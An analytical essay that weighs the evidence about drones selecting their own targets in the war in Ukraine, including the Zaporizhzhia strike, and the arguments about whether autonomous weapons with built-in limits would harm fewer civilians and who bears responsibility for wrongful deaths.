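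The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. The panel did not claim that it had killed anyone on its own initiative, though journalists soon wondered whether it was the first machine to do so, as in Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021). The panel's first sentence lists several kinds of weapon joined by "or" and does not attribute any particular attack to the Kargu-2. The second describes how the weapons were set up, not what any of them did. People can also operate the Kargu-2 manually, as the American broadcaster KPBS (2021) reported, so its presence on a battlefield does not show who or what picked the targets.

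The panel did not say for certain that the drone killed anyone either. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal commentary published at the US military academy, points this out, although Axios thought the panel implied that soldiers had probably died. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company had obvious reasons to deny it, so the denial is weak evidence. But those who say an autonomous killing took place have to prove it, and two ambiguous sentences are not enough. The passage also concerns fighters and convoys, so it offers no evidence about harm to civilians.

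### Russia's V2U

The evidence about Russia's V2U strike drone is better because Ukraine has recovered several. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, writes that Russia first fielded it in early 2025 and that Ukrainian analysts found an onboard computer running decision-making software. Versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. She concludes that the V2U can select and attack a target by itself after launch.

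The drone probably did choose its own target, but the missing radio shows only that nobody was steering it at the end, which is also true of a pre-programmed strike drone. The evidence for autonomous selection is the drone's software, and the published descriptions of that software come from Ukraine.

The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, makes the more serious claim that V2Us had already attacked groups of people, including at markets. If the attacks took place as described, such drones had harmed civilians well before the Zaporizhzhia strike. But the entry's summary, which was computer-generated from press coverage, names no market or victim and is too vague to establish that. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* states that Russia's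 earlier tests of independent targeting had produced no reported deaths.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the *New York Times* that in recent months Ukraine had also tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reports him as saying that the targets were fuel depots and military equipment and that no civilians died. McAuliffe writes that the drone is not yet in mass production.

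Fedorov's account is reasonable evidence that Ukraine ran such tests, but weak evidence about their results. He was in a position to know, but he also had reasons to present Ukraine's weapons as advanced and harmless to civilians. At a press conference on 1 July, while still minister, he attributed the strikes in Crimea to a "new technological stage" of the war, and Interfax-Ukraine's report of the event contains nothing about drones choosing targets. His statement that no civilians died is hard to check because UN monitors cannot enter occupied territory.

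Other Ukrainian claims are less clear. McAuliffe mentions reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, but adds that the drones may have followed a programme that people set in advance. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes a small swarm whose members coordinated their attack on Russian forces. Drones could decide when and how to attack without choosing the target, for example if a commander picked a trench and left three drones to work out which of them goes first.

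### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones since May 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a large city close to the front in southern Ukraine. On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a government adviser on military technology known as Flash, warned that Russia had begun using autonomous versions of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, on a large scale. OBOZ.UA reported that residents could no longer rely on drone detectors, which might not pick up these aircraft.

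Three days later, the region's governor said Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning, Censor.NET reported. By that evening the rescue service had counted two dead and nine injured, one of them an eight-year-old boy, according to Glavnoe.in.ua, a Ukrainian news site.

Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station in Ukraine, 14 kilometres from the front line. None of the drones was transmitting a radio signal. Investigators believe that as one approached, its software searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, most likely the station's propane tanks. The first reports treated the strike as an ordinary drone attack. On 24 August the *New York Times* published an investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the people who examined the wreckage. The fullest summary of the investigation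 is Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

An apartment block stood between the drone and the tanks, and The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around it. The drone hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, had tried to run as it came towards her, and she died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

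The accounts from July and August differ in some details. On the day of the attack, the governor said a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars, and the rescue service gave the young woman's age as 18. Several drones flew that morning, so the governor may have been describing a different impact, or his information may have been incomplete. These differences do not affect the question of whether the drone was autonomous.

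### What investigators inferred from the wreckage

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, lists the evidence that the drones were autonomous. They carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and nobody detected any transmissions from them, so it is very unlikely that a pilot was flying them. Rzeczpospolita notes, though, that a drone following a programmed route would not need an antenna either.

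Investigators also found small commercial computers from the American chipmaker Nvidia inside the drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The drones could therefore process images, but they might have done so only to navigate, and the computer did contain pictures of the terrain for that purpose.

The most important evidence is the code on the computer, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists said it showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only navigates does not need a list of objects to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the system was pre-programmed and that its makers had trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects.

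This evidence has not been independently linked to the three deaths. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, but according to Rzeczpospolita these came from earlier attacks. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Ukrainian officials said the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but outsiders have not been able to confirm this. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

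The drone that killed the three people transmitted no radio signals, and the recovered drones had no antennas for contact with an operator. They probably all worked the same way, even if the recovered ones came from earlier attacks. It is less clear what the fatal drone was aiming at, because it hit a wall on the way. The point of impact therefore doesn't show which object the software had selected, or whether it had selected one by then.

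### Did the software choose the target or only the aim point?

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. According to Rzeczpospolita, her judgment depends on the findings about the attack being confirmed, a condition that several other outlets left out. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the deaths as the first that experts believe Russia inflicted without a human in the loop.

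McAuliffe describes the same strike as "partial autonomy", saying that people picked the general target area and the software picked the final strike point. Meduza and The Insider also report that operators directed the drone at a specific petrol station, but Hindustan Times writes that they sent it to an area without designating a target.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, people chose it, and the software only worked out where on the site an explosion would do most damage. If it was a propane tank, nobody had picked out that tank, and the software was looking for any object of a type it had been trained to recognise. The ICRC's definition depends on whether the user chose the specific target, so whether this case meets it depends on which description is right.

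Whether the drone was autonomous depends largely on whether its software would have attacked a similar tank outside the petrol station, such as one behind a house two streets before it. If so, the operators had chosen only a district and a class of objects, and the weapon was autonomous under both the ICRC and US definitions. If the software could attack only within the station's boundaries, the drone was closer to a guided munition that picks its own aim point. None of the published accounts of the code includes this detail. On present evidence, "autonomous" is probably the better label, because the software was trained on a category of object and nobody was watching at the end of the flight. "Fully autonomous" suggests that the drone also chose to attack a petrol station, which it apparently did not.

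Russian operators sent explosives to a petrol station in a populated city, and the drone crashed into a building on its way. That caused the deaths, whatever label the drone is given. The software did not mistake a student for a soldier. A pre-programmed strike drone could have hit the same wall. A pilot with a live picture might have flown around the building or turned away on seeing people, though the crews in Kherson saw people clearly and attacked them anyway. If the drone had worked as intended and set off the propane tanks, it might have killed more people. The strike is therefore evidence of unreliable flying and of a human decision to attack a dangerous place, but it provides very little evidence of how well such software distinguishes civilians from combatants.

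Rzeczpospolita reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have already adapted by stretching nets over hundreds of kilometres of road and hanging plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for recognition software to identify.

### Terminal guidance is now routine

Most drones that news reports describe as AI-powered have only terminal guidance, which steers the drone to a target that a person has chosen. Hindustan Times reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both now use it routinely. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its connection in November 2025 but still hit the Russian tank its operator had selected.

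Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting figure, so the scale is unclear. In tests the ministry ran that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The ministry says a person still decides whether to use the technology.

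The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a drone guidance module, claims that its product multiplies hit rates by two to five. A fivefold increase is possible only if at most one drone in five hit its target before, which may well be true where jamming is heavy but would not be true everywhere. The hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the object its operator marked, so if that object is a farmer's truck, better guidance makes the farmer's death more likely.

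Some drones are hard to classify as human-operated or autonomous. In March 2026 soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described drones called Bumblebees, made by a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to LB.ua, the software helps pick a target from a database of possible targets, locks on to it and guides the drone in. The drone can work with or without a pilot. It is unclear from this description whether a person still chooses the target when there is no pilot.

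### How widespread is autonomous targeting?

Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, gave the highest estimate. On 29 October 2026 he said that dozens of Molniya drones with this technology were attacking every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector alone, according to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site. Three dozen a day would be more than a thousand a month. He described drones that can follow a road and attack lorries or fuel tankers they recognise. Novyny.LIVE reports other examples from him, such as a drone that follows a railway line until it finds a locomotive, and adds that the software can detect gatherings of people and vehicles.

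It is unclear in how many of those daily attacks the drones chose their own targets. Beskrestnov was describing both the ability to navigate by comparing the camera picture with stored images and the ability to find something to attack, so his figure may include drones that only navigate by themselves. The two abilities are easily confused, and reports of another of his examples disagree about whether the drone chose its target. Novyny.LIVE says a drone from Crimea discovered a Ukrainian port facility on its own. Glavcom says it found a designated object and demonstrated autonomous navigation, which means people had chosen the target.

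Other observers see much less autonomous targeting. Autonomous Weapons Watch found that by August 2026 no weapon in routine use operated fully autonomously from first detection to impact, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026). This test is stricter than the ICRC's definition and would exclude a drone that people send to a particular district. The news agency AFP also reported in November that autonomous weapons were not yet widespread, according to LB.ua. McAuliffe writes that reliable numbers are unavailable even for drones with AI guidance of any kind, and that such drones seem to be a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. A small percentage of millions can still be tens of thousands of drones, so some units can use the technology routinely even if it is rare overall.

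According to the same AFP report, analysts have recorded the United States using autonomous weapons in strikes on Iran. LB.ua's account of the report does not name a weapon, date, place or analyst. Gizmodo presumes a link between the Iran attacks and a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, but that refusal is not evidence that anyone used such a weapon. The best-documented American use of AI in that war is the Maven decision-support system, which is not an autonomous weapon. The analysts may have meant a different system, but their claim is very weak evidence until someone identifies it.

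### What nobody has counted

To find out how dangerous autonomous drones are to civilians, researchers would need to know how many an army launched, how many hit the kind of target they were meant to hit, how many hit something else, and how many civilians died. Nobody appears to have published a dataset with those figures. The UN monitors in Ukraine classify drone casualties by the range of the weapon, not by whether a person or software selected the target, so their monthly totals don't show how many casualties autonomous drones caused.

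Public trackers of AI incidents are a poor substitute for detailed accounts. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) has a computer-generated summary in which the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to those accounts, people selected the petrol station, but the drone hit an apartment building. Anyone counting autonomous strikes from this entry would wrongly record that the drone chose the petrol station and hit it.

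The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, since a successful strike destroys much of the evidence. Journalists can visit Zaporizhzhia but not Russian-occupied Crimea, and a strike that kills three civilians attracts more attention than one that burns an empty lorry. The reports describe what the Russian software was trained to attack but don't mention anything it was meant to avoid, so they don't show how a drone with a no-strike list or a ban on attacking near homes would perform. Even if every Ukrainian claim about the Zaporizhzhia strike is correct, the three deaths could have come from a few dozen launches of such drones or from several thousand, and those would imply very different levels of danger.

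## Would autonomous drones with built-in limits kill fewer civilians?

There is no count of what autonomous drones have hit, so their advocates and critics argue from the known failings of people and software. The evidence makes it plausible that such drones would harm fewer civilians than frightened or hurried soldiers do where most vehicles are military. There is much less reason to expect this on a road full of farmers' trucks. An army that carried out many more strikes could also kill more civilians overall, even if each strike became safer.

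### Why machines might be more humane

The case for autonomy starts with soldiers' misconduct. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, relies on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that largely supports Arkin, concludes that an autonomous weapon only has to be morally better than the average soldier, not perfect.

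Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues that machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than people do. They feel no fear, and no anger over a dead friend. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", a form of confirmation bias that affects people under stress. He cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The example supports his point because the ship's computer had recorded that the aircraft was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

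Fear for their own lives has also led soldiers to kill civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing on people and vehicles that seemed threatening at checkpoints and near convoys. The troops tended to fire from much further away than self-defence required. An autonomous machine at a checkpoint could let a car come closer before deciding whether to fire, but so could the operator of a remotely controlled one.

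The same difficulty affects much of the American government's case. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, lists five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

1. Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves when they are no longer needed.
2. Software could find civilians in hours of surveillance video.
3. Planners could estimate the effects of a strike more accurately.
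4. Weapons could identify, track, select and engage targets automatically.
5. Troops could rely less on immediate fire in self-defence.

Only the fourth item necessarily involves a machine selecting targets, and several of the paper's examples under that heading are munitions that home in on something a person has chosen. One example is the handful of laser-guided bombs that destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years. This is good evidence that precision can reduce the number of bombs dropped, but people aimed those bombs. A closer example of a machine selecting targets is the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases smaller munitions with sensors that search for armoured vehicles.

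A second paper, the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), adds that weapons could keep automatic logs and flag unusual uses for investigation, much as banks flag suspicious card payments. Engineers could then correct errors through software updates. If investigators found that drones were mistaking bread lorries for army trucks, one update could reach the whole fleet within days, whereas retraining thousands of operators might take months. Rinesi's opinion piece *I Want Autonomous Killer Drones* (2012) makes the same point more bluntly, arguing that even buggy software can be debugged.

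The most distinctive advantage of autonomous drones is probably that an error can be corrected across a whole fleet, but somebody has to discover the error first. When a drone explodes on impact, its log data are lost unless it has already transmitted them, and the Russian drones recovered after attacks on Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator. Human-operated drones often record video too, but the American military took more than two weeks to publicly admit its mistake in the Kabul strike, even though it had footage.

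### What studies of real incidents show

In a 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, former US government adviser Larry Lewis found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In these cases the troops hit the people they were aiming at but were wrong about who those people were.

In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people moving on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across their back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four other children, all aged 6 to 17. The children had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

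Misidentification on this scale is some of the best evidence advocates of autonomy have, because it shows that keeping a person in charge does not reliably protect civilians. But a system trained to find people carrying long metal objects on that ridge might have misidentified the girls too.

Lewis also reports that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. This comparison is fairer than one between strikes in Pakistan and strikes in Afghanistan, because both kinds of aircraft were flying in the same war. But Lewis gives only the ratio, not the number of strikes, and warns that it applies to a particular period and setting. He attributes the difference to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. Commanders also trusted the drones' cameras and precise weapons so much that they adopted inadequate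 procedures for choosing targets. An army that trusted autonomous drones because of their built-in limits could make the same mistake.

People can also reduce civilian harm without giving up control to machines. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan studied normal daily life in an area before attacking, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year and continued to fall. The available data showed no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. Other things were changing in the war at the same time, so the reforms may not explain the whole decline.

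A single technical solution seems unlikely because incidents have different causes. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 cases, each of which involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. Software that recognises vehicles well might close one pathway but leave others open, such as an out-of-date map or an order that permits too much.

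### Surrender, deception and unfamiliar roads

Human Rights Watch has long argued that sensors and software cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* replies that this depends on the task. Britain's Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, mainly has to distinguish tanks from passenger cars, while an armed robot at a checkpoint would have to judge people. The reply is reasonable, but it applies to far fewer weapons than the general claim that machines would be more humane.

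Arkin accepts part of the criticism, and says that recognising people who have surrendered or can no longer fight is one of the problems still to be solved. Arkin (2015) recommended using autonomous weapons only for specialised missions such as countering snipers, and in high-intensity wars between states, where they would be less likely to encounter civilians. He wanted a moratorium until research showed whether they could protect civilians better than soldiers do.

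An enemy can also exploit a target profile. In 2003 Iraqi forces misused the Red Crescent emblem and placed military equipment at protected sites. Troops who know a drone's target profile could park a heated decoy truck that matches it beside a clinic. A human operator might also be deceived, but could notice that the truck had not moved for two days or ask someone nearby to check.

Lewis uses self-driving cars to illustrate the problem of unfamiliar situations. An early study found that they were five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. The cars obeyed the rules but did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes. The study covered only a small amount of driving, and the driverless taxi company Waymo has since reported fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, which is some evidence in favour of autonomy. But drones face enemies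 who try to deceive them, and engineers can collect far less data from a battlefield that changes every week than from city streets.

Software also tends to repeat its errors. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and killed both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot system, in Iraq, classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the system into operating mode without checking the track, and it fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

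Drones running the same software may all make the same mistake, while human operators will make different ones. Suppose an update causes drones to mistake a common white van for an army truck. If they strike three of these vans a day and the army takes 20 days to notice, they will hit 60 vans. A correction could then stop the error in every drone at once. So whether uniform software saves lives depends largely on how quickly someone finds out what the drones actually hit, which can take a very long time in occupied territory.

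The ICRC therefore stresses predictability and limits on where, when and against what people use these weapons. According to Lewis, the ICRC also thought in 2018 that a person would probably still need to control the last step of an attack, for example by being able to cancel it.

### Why 95 per cent accuracy is not enough

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are military. A drone's software marks 95 per cent of the military vehicles as military, but also 2 per cent of the civilian ones. It will therefore mark 19 military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones. If the drone strikes every vehicle the software marks, about half of the vehicles it hits will be civilian.

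Now suppose 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The same software will mark 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. Only about 2 per cent of the vehicles hit will be civilian, because more of the traffic is military.

In general, let *p* be the share of vehicles that are military, *s* the share of military vehicles that the software finds, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags. Then:

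**civilian share of strikes = f(1 − p) ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)]**

The table also includes a stricter threshold, at which the software finds 70 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of civilian ones.

| Traffic | Threshold | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 980 civilian | Ordinary | 19 | About 20 | About 51% |
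| 500 military, 500 civilian | Ordinary | 475 | 10 | About 2% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | Strict | 14 | About 2 | About 12% |
| 500 military, 500 civilian | Strict | 350 | 1 | About 0.3% |

The strict threshold prevents nine-tenths of the civilian hits. Yet the civilian share of strikes is still about six times as high on the mostly civilian road with the strict threshold as on the road where half the traffic is military with the ordinary threshold. Limits on area and time change the traffic a drone meets, so they can reduce the civilian share of strikes more than better recognition software can.

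The percentages are invented, and real errors would be less regular. A drone that circles over the road may examine the same van many times. If each look had an independent 2 per cent risk of error, the risk of at least one error in ten looks would be about 18 per cent. But the looks would not be independent, because a van that resembles an army truck will keep resembling one, while most other vans will never trigger the software.

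The American paper of 2019 treats a very low rate of "false positives", or civilian objects wrongly marked as military, as one reason to rely on an automated assessment, but adds that other information should support it. The table shows why this supporting information matters, since the false-positive rate is the same on both roads at each threshold. The same arithmetic applies to a human crew. If it wrongly suspected 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and fired at everything it suspected, it would also hit many civilians on the first road.

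*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on certifying such systems, distinguishes fixed, known targets from potential threats that emerge during an operation. According to the article, autonomous weapons cannot yet handle the second kind. But armed forces may not limit these weapons to fixed, known targets. In a US Army War College study, Deveraux (2026) examines how they might use autonomous weapons to attack critical targets, protect forces and deny terrain to an enemy. Denying an enemy an empty mountain pass would put few civilians at risk, but doing the same on a road between villages would recreate the situation in the first row of the table.

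### Safer strikes can still kill more people

The error rate is only part of the total harm:

**civilian casualties = number of strikes × share of strikes that harm civilians × average casualties in those strikes**

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes with human-operated drones, and one in ten harms civilians, with an average of two casualties each time. The total is 200 civilian casualties. Now suppose autonomous drones reduce the share of harmful strikes to 4 per cent, and the average stays at two casualties. If the army still carried out 1,000 strikes, the total would fall to 80, but if it carried out 3,000, the total would rise to 240. The total would be 200 again at 2,500 strikes, so the autonomous drones would reduce civilian casualties only if the army carried out fewer strikes than that.

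The number of strikes could rise because one soldier might launch a dozen autonomous drones, whereas most small drones need a pilot's attention throughout the flight. Jamming would also stop fewer autonomous drones. Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, adds that exaggerated faith in the weapons' precision could encourage excessive use. The legal rule of proportionality would not necessarily prevent this, because expected harm is assessed separately for each attack, so all 3,000 strikes could be lawful even if more civilians died overall.

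More drone strikes could also save civilians if they replaced more harmful attacks, such as shelling a village, so the total should include casualties from all weapons. If artillery casualties fell from 300 to 100, there would be 160 fewer casualties overall, even with the extra 40 from drones. If the army kept firing as many shells as before, the 40 would add to the total. No published data show which outcome is more likely.

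### Compared with whom?

Advocates and critics often reach opposite conclusions because they compare autonomous drones with different alternatives. Each row of this invented example covers 1,000 strikes on the same stretch of road.

| Who or what selects the target | Strikes that harm civilians |
|---|---|
| Average operator | 80 |
| Careful operator | 30 |
| Autonomous drone with built-in limits | 40 |
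| Average operator whose drone has the same limits | 25 |

The autonomous drone halves the number of harmful strikes, but it does worse than a careful operator. The army could have had fewer harmful strikes than in either case by putting the limits on its existing drones and keeping the operators.

Autonomous drones might well kill fewer civilians than the average human operator on some missions, but the average operator is a low standard. The comparison makes sense if an army has already tried and failed to improve its crews. The Afghan reforms suggest that many armies have not reached that point.

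Few operators in a long war have time, good information and orders that reward restraint, but critics sometimes compare a careful operator who has all three with a drone that has only a crude target profile. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the rules of just war to defend autonomous weapons. According to Lewis, they see no moral dilemma if the weapons put civilians at less risk than human combatants do. Whether a weapon meets that test depends heavily on which human combatants it is compared with.

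Isolating the effect of removing the operator requires comparing an autonomous drone with a human-operated one that has the same limits. For example, in October 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired, because its rules would have included the hospital's coordinates. But the American investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list. An autonomous drone launched without the list would also have lacked the hospital's coordinates. A lock that kept the weapons disarmed until someone had loaded the list could have protected the hospital whether or not people were flying the aircraft.

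Lewis and Ilachinski suggest several uses of software that leave the final decision to a person. It could warn a crew when someone new walks into the target area, or when a building looks different from the picture planners used to estimate the harm. It could also detect that the crew has lost track of one car and started following another. Lewis and Ilachinski examined the Kabul strike and concluded that such tools might have helped prevent it. They did this analysis after the event, so it shows how the tools could be useful but not how often they would work.

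A person can also catch the software's errors. On the road with 20 military vehicles, the software wrongly marked about 20 civilian vehicles as targets. If an operator checked each one on video and rejected three-quarters of the mistakes, drones would hit about five civilian vehicles. If automation bias led the operator to approve everything within seconds, drones would hit about 20. Operators would also reject some real targets, which would put the military at a disadvantage and occasionally endanger other people.

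A human-operated drone is sometimes not a realistic alternative to an autonomous one, because jamming cuts the link or an incoming missile leaves the operator no time to react. Gubrud, who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that they could compare well with a 500-pound bomb dropped on a building that may contain civilians. Before launching an autonomous drone, a commander would still have to consider other options, such as terminal guidance, a later strike or no strike at all.

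Lewis argues that if autonomous weapons proved safer, the legal duty to take precautions might oblige states to use them, whereas the ICRC cites the same duty in favour of weapons that let a person intervene. Both compare the weapon with the best feasible alternative, so under the law, too, the average soldier is the wrong standard.

### Who sets the limits?

All these comparisons assume that the people using the drones want to spare civilians. Another United States paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), describes the central task as ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That is reassuring only if those intentions are lawful. The crews who hunted civilians in Kherson could have sent an autonomous drone to attack any car in their "red zone", or set ambulances as its target profile.

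*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that another military could program its drones to fire by default in uncertain cases. An army could also leave out the no-strike list, or set the permitted number of civilian deaths so high that the limit rarely prevented a strike. These drones would be working as designed, and better target recognition would help them find the people they kill.

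Someone who wants to kill civilians can already do so with a human-operated drone, but autonomy could make the problem worse because a small group could attack many people without finding a willing pilot for each drone. Pilots sometimes refuse orders or tell investigators what they did, whereas an autonomous drone will follow its profile. Its log could be strong evidence of a crime, but the people who ordered the attack would probably control the log.

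Even an army with better intentions may not make civilian protection a priority. Lewis and Ilachinski write that they do not see militaries around the world seeking equipment because it reduces civilian harm. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work on reducing civilian harm after issuing a 2022 plan that included using AI tools for that purpose, but Hegseth later cut most of the staff. Built-in limits need people to keep the drones' maps current and investigate mistakes, and the government that introduces the limits can also dismiss those people.

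### What evidence would settle the question?

A good trial would show the same situations to three groups: ordinary crews, crews whose drones have built-in limits, and software that selects targets on its own under the same limits. Researchers could use recordings from real flights if they had confirmed on the ground what each vehicle was. The recordings should include bad weather, decoys, families fleeing on a military road and soldiers trying to surrender. The mix of civilian and military traffic should match that of the places where the army intends to use the drones. An operator watching a recording cannot fly closer for another look, so the trial would also need live exercises.

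The researchers would count the civilian vehicles each group chose to strike and the military vehicles it missed. The trial would have to be large. Even if the software made no mistakes with 300 civilian vehicles, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the researchers would need about 2,300 civilian vehicles in each group, according to the standard calculation. They would also need many crews, since one careless crew could distort the result.

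Armies could then run the software on human-operated drones without letting it fire. The software would record what it would have attacked, and investigators could compare that record with what the operators did and what the vehicles turned out to be. The test would put nobody at additional risk and would expose the software to real weather and attempts at deception.

Tests like these would measure errors but not how often an army would use the weapon. To measure that, researchers would need a record of every launch, including flights that ended without a strike, and of the limits active on each flight. Nobody has yet published such a record. Independent investigators would have to check the casualties, because armies often do not know whom they have killed. UN monitors could help by recording whether a person or software selected the target, when they can tell from the wreckage.

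The raw rates from such a record could still mislead. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the share of strikes harming civilians depends on the surroundings, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. If commanders sent autonomous drones to empty fields and human crews to towns, the autonomous drones would look safer even if their software were worse. Researchers would have to compare similar missions in similar places. They would also have to count casualties from all weapons to see whether the drones had replaced other attacks or added to them. Any result would apply only to the software tested, so an army that retrained the network or changed the target profile would have to repeat the test.

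## Does it matter whether a person or a machine decides to kill?

Even if such tests showed that autonomous and human-operated drones killed the same number of civilians in the same conditions, many people would object to letting software select the targets. Some worry that nobody would answer for a wrongful death. Others think that a human should make any decision to kill, or that someone should always be able to show mercy. These objections apply to killing soldiers as well as civilians, because soldiers are usually the intended targets.

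### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument about blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is hard to say whom a court should try for the machine's attack. The argument runs as follows:

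1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not to blame if they warned that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not to blame if the machine really chose its own target, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
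4. The machine is not to blame, because blame makes sense only for something that people could punish, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

When nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death, there is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap". Sparrow thinks the gap matters because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Courts also need someone to prosecute if the laws of war are to have any force. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody at fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

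Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but they understand too little to be blamed for what they do. He expects robots to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that form and revise their own aims, a narrower group than its title suggests. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer knows that a shell may land off target and is responsible if it does. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still of this kind. A drone that attacks whatever looks like an army truck is too, since it never revises its aims. If it kills a farmer, then by Sparrow's reasoning the commander who sent it to a road that farmers use is responsible.

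### Blaming the person who launches

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that people remain responsible even for weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict. Those who launch such a weapon know that it may do something unforeseen, and they choose to expose others to that risk. A commander can't know that a drone will hit a particular van, but does know that vans use the road. Launching the drone may be reasonable over an empty desert but reckless near a market, and the commander is responsible for that choice.

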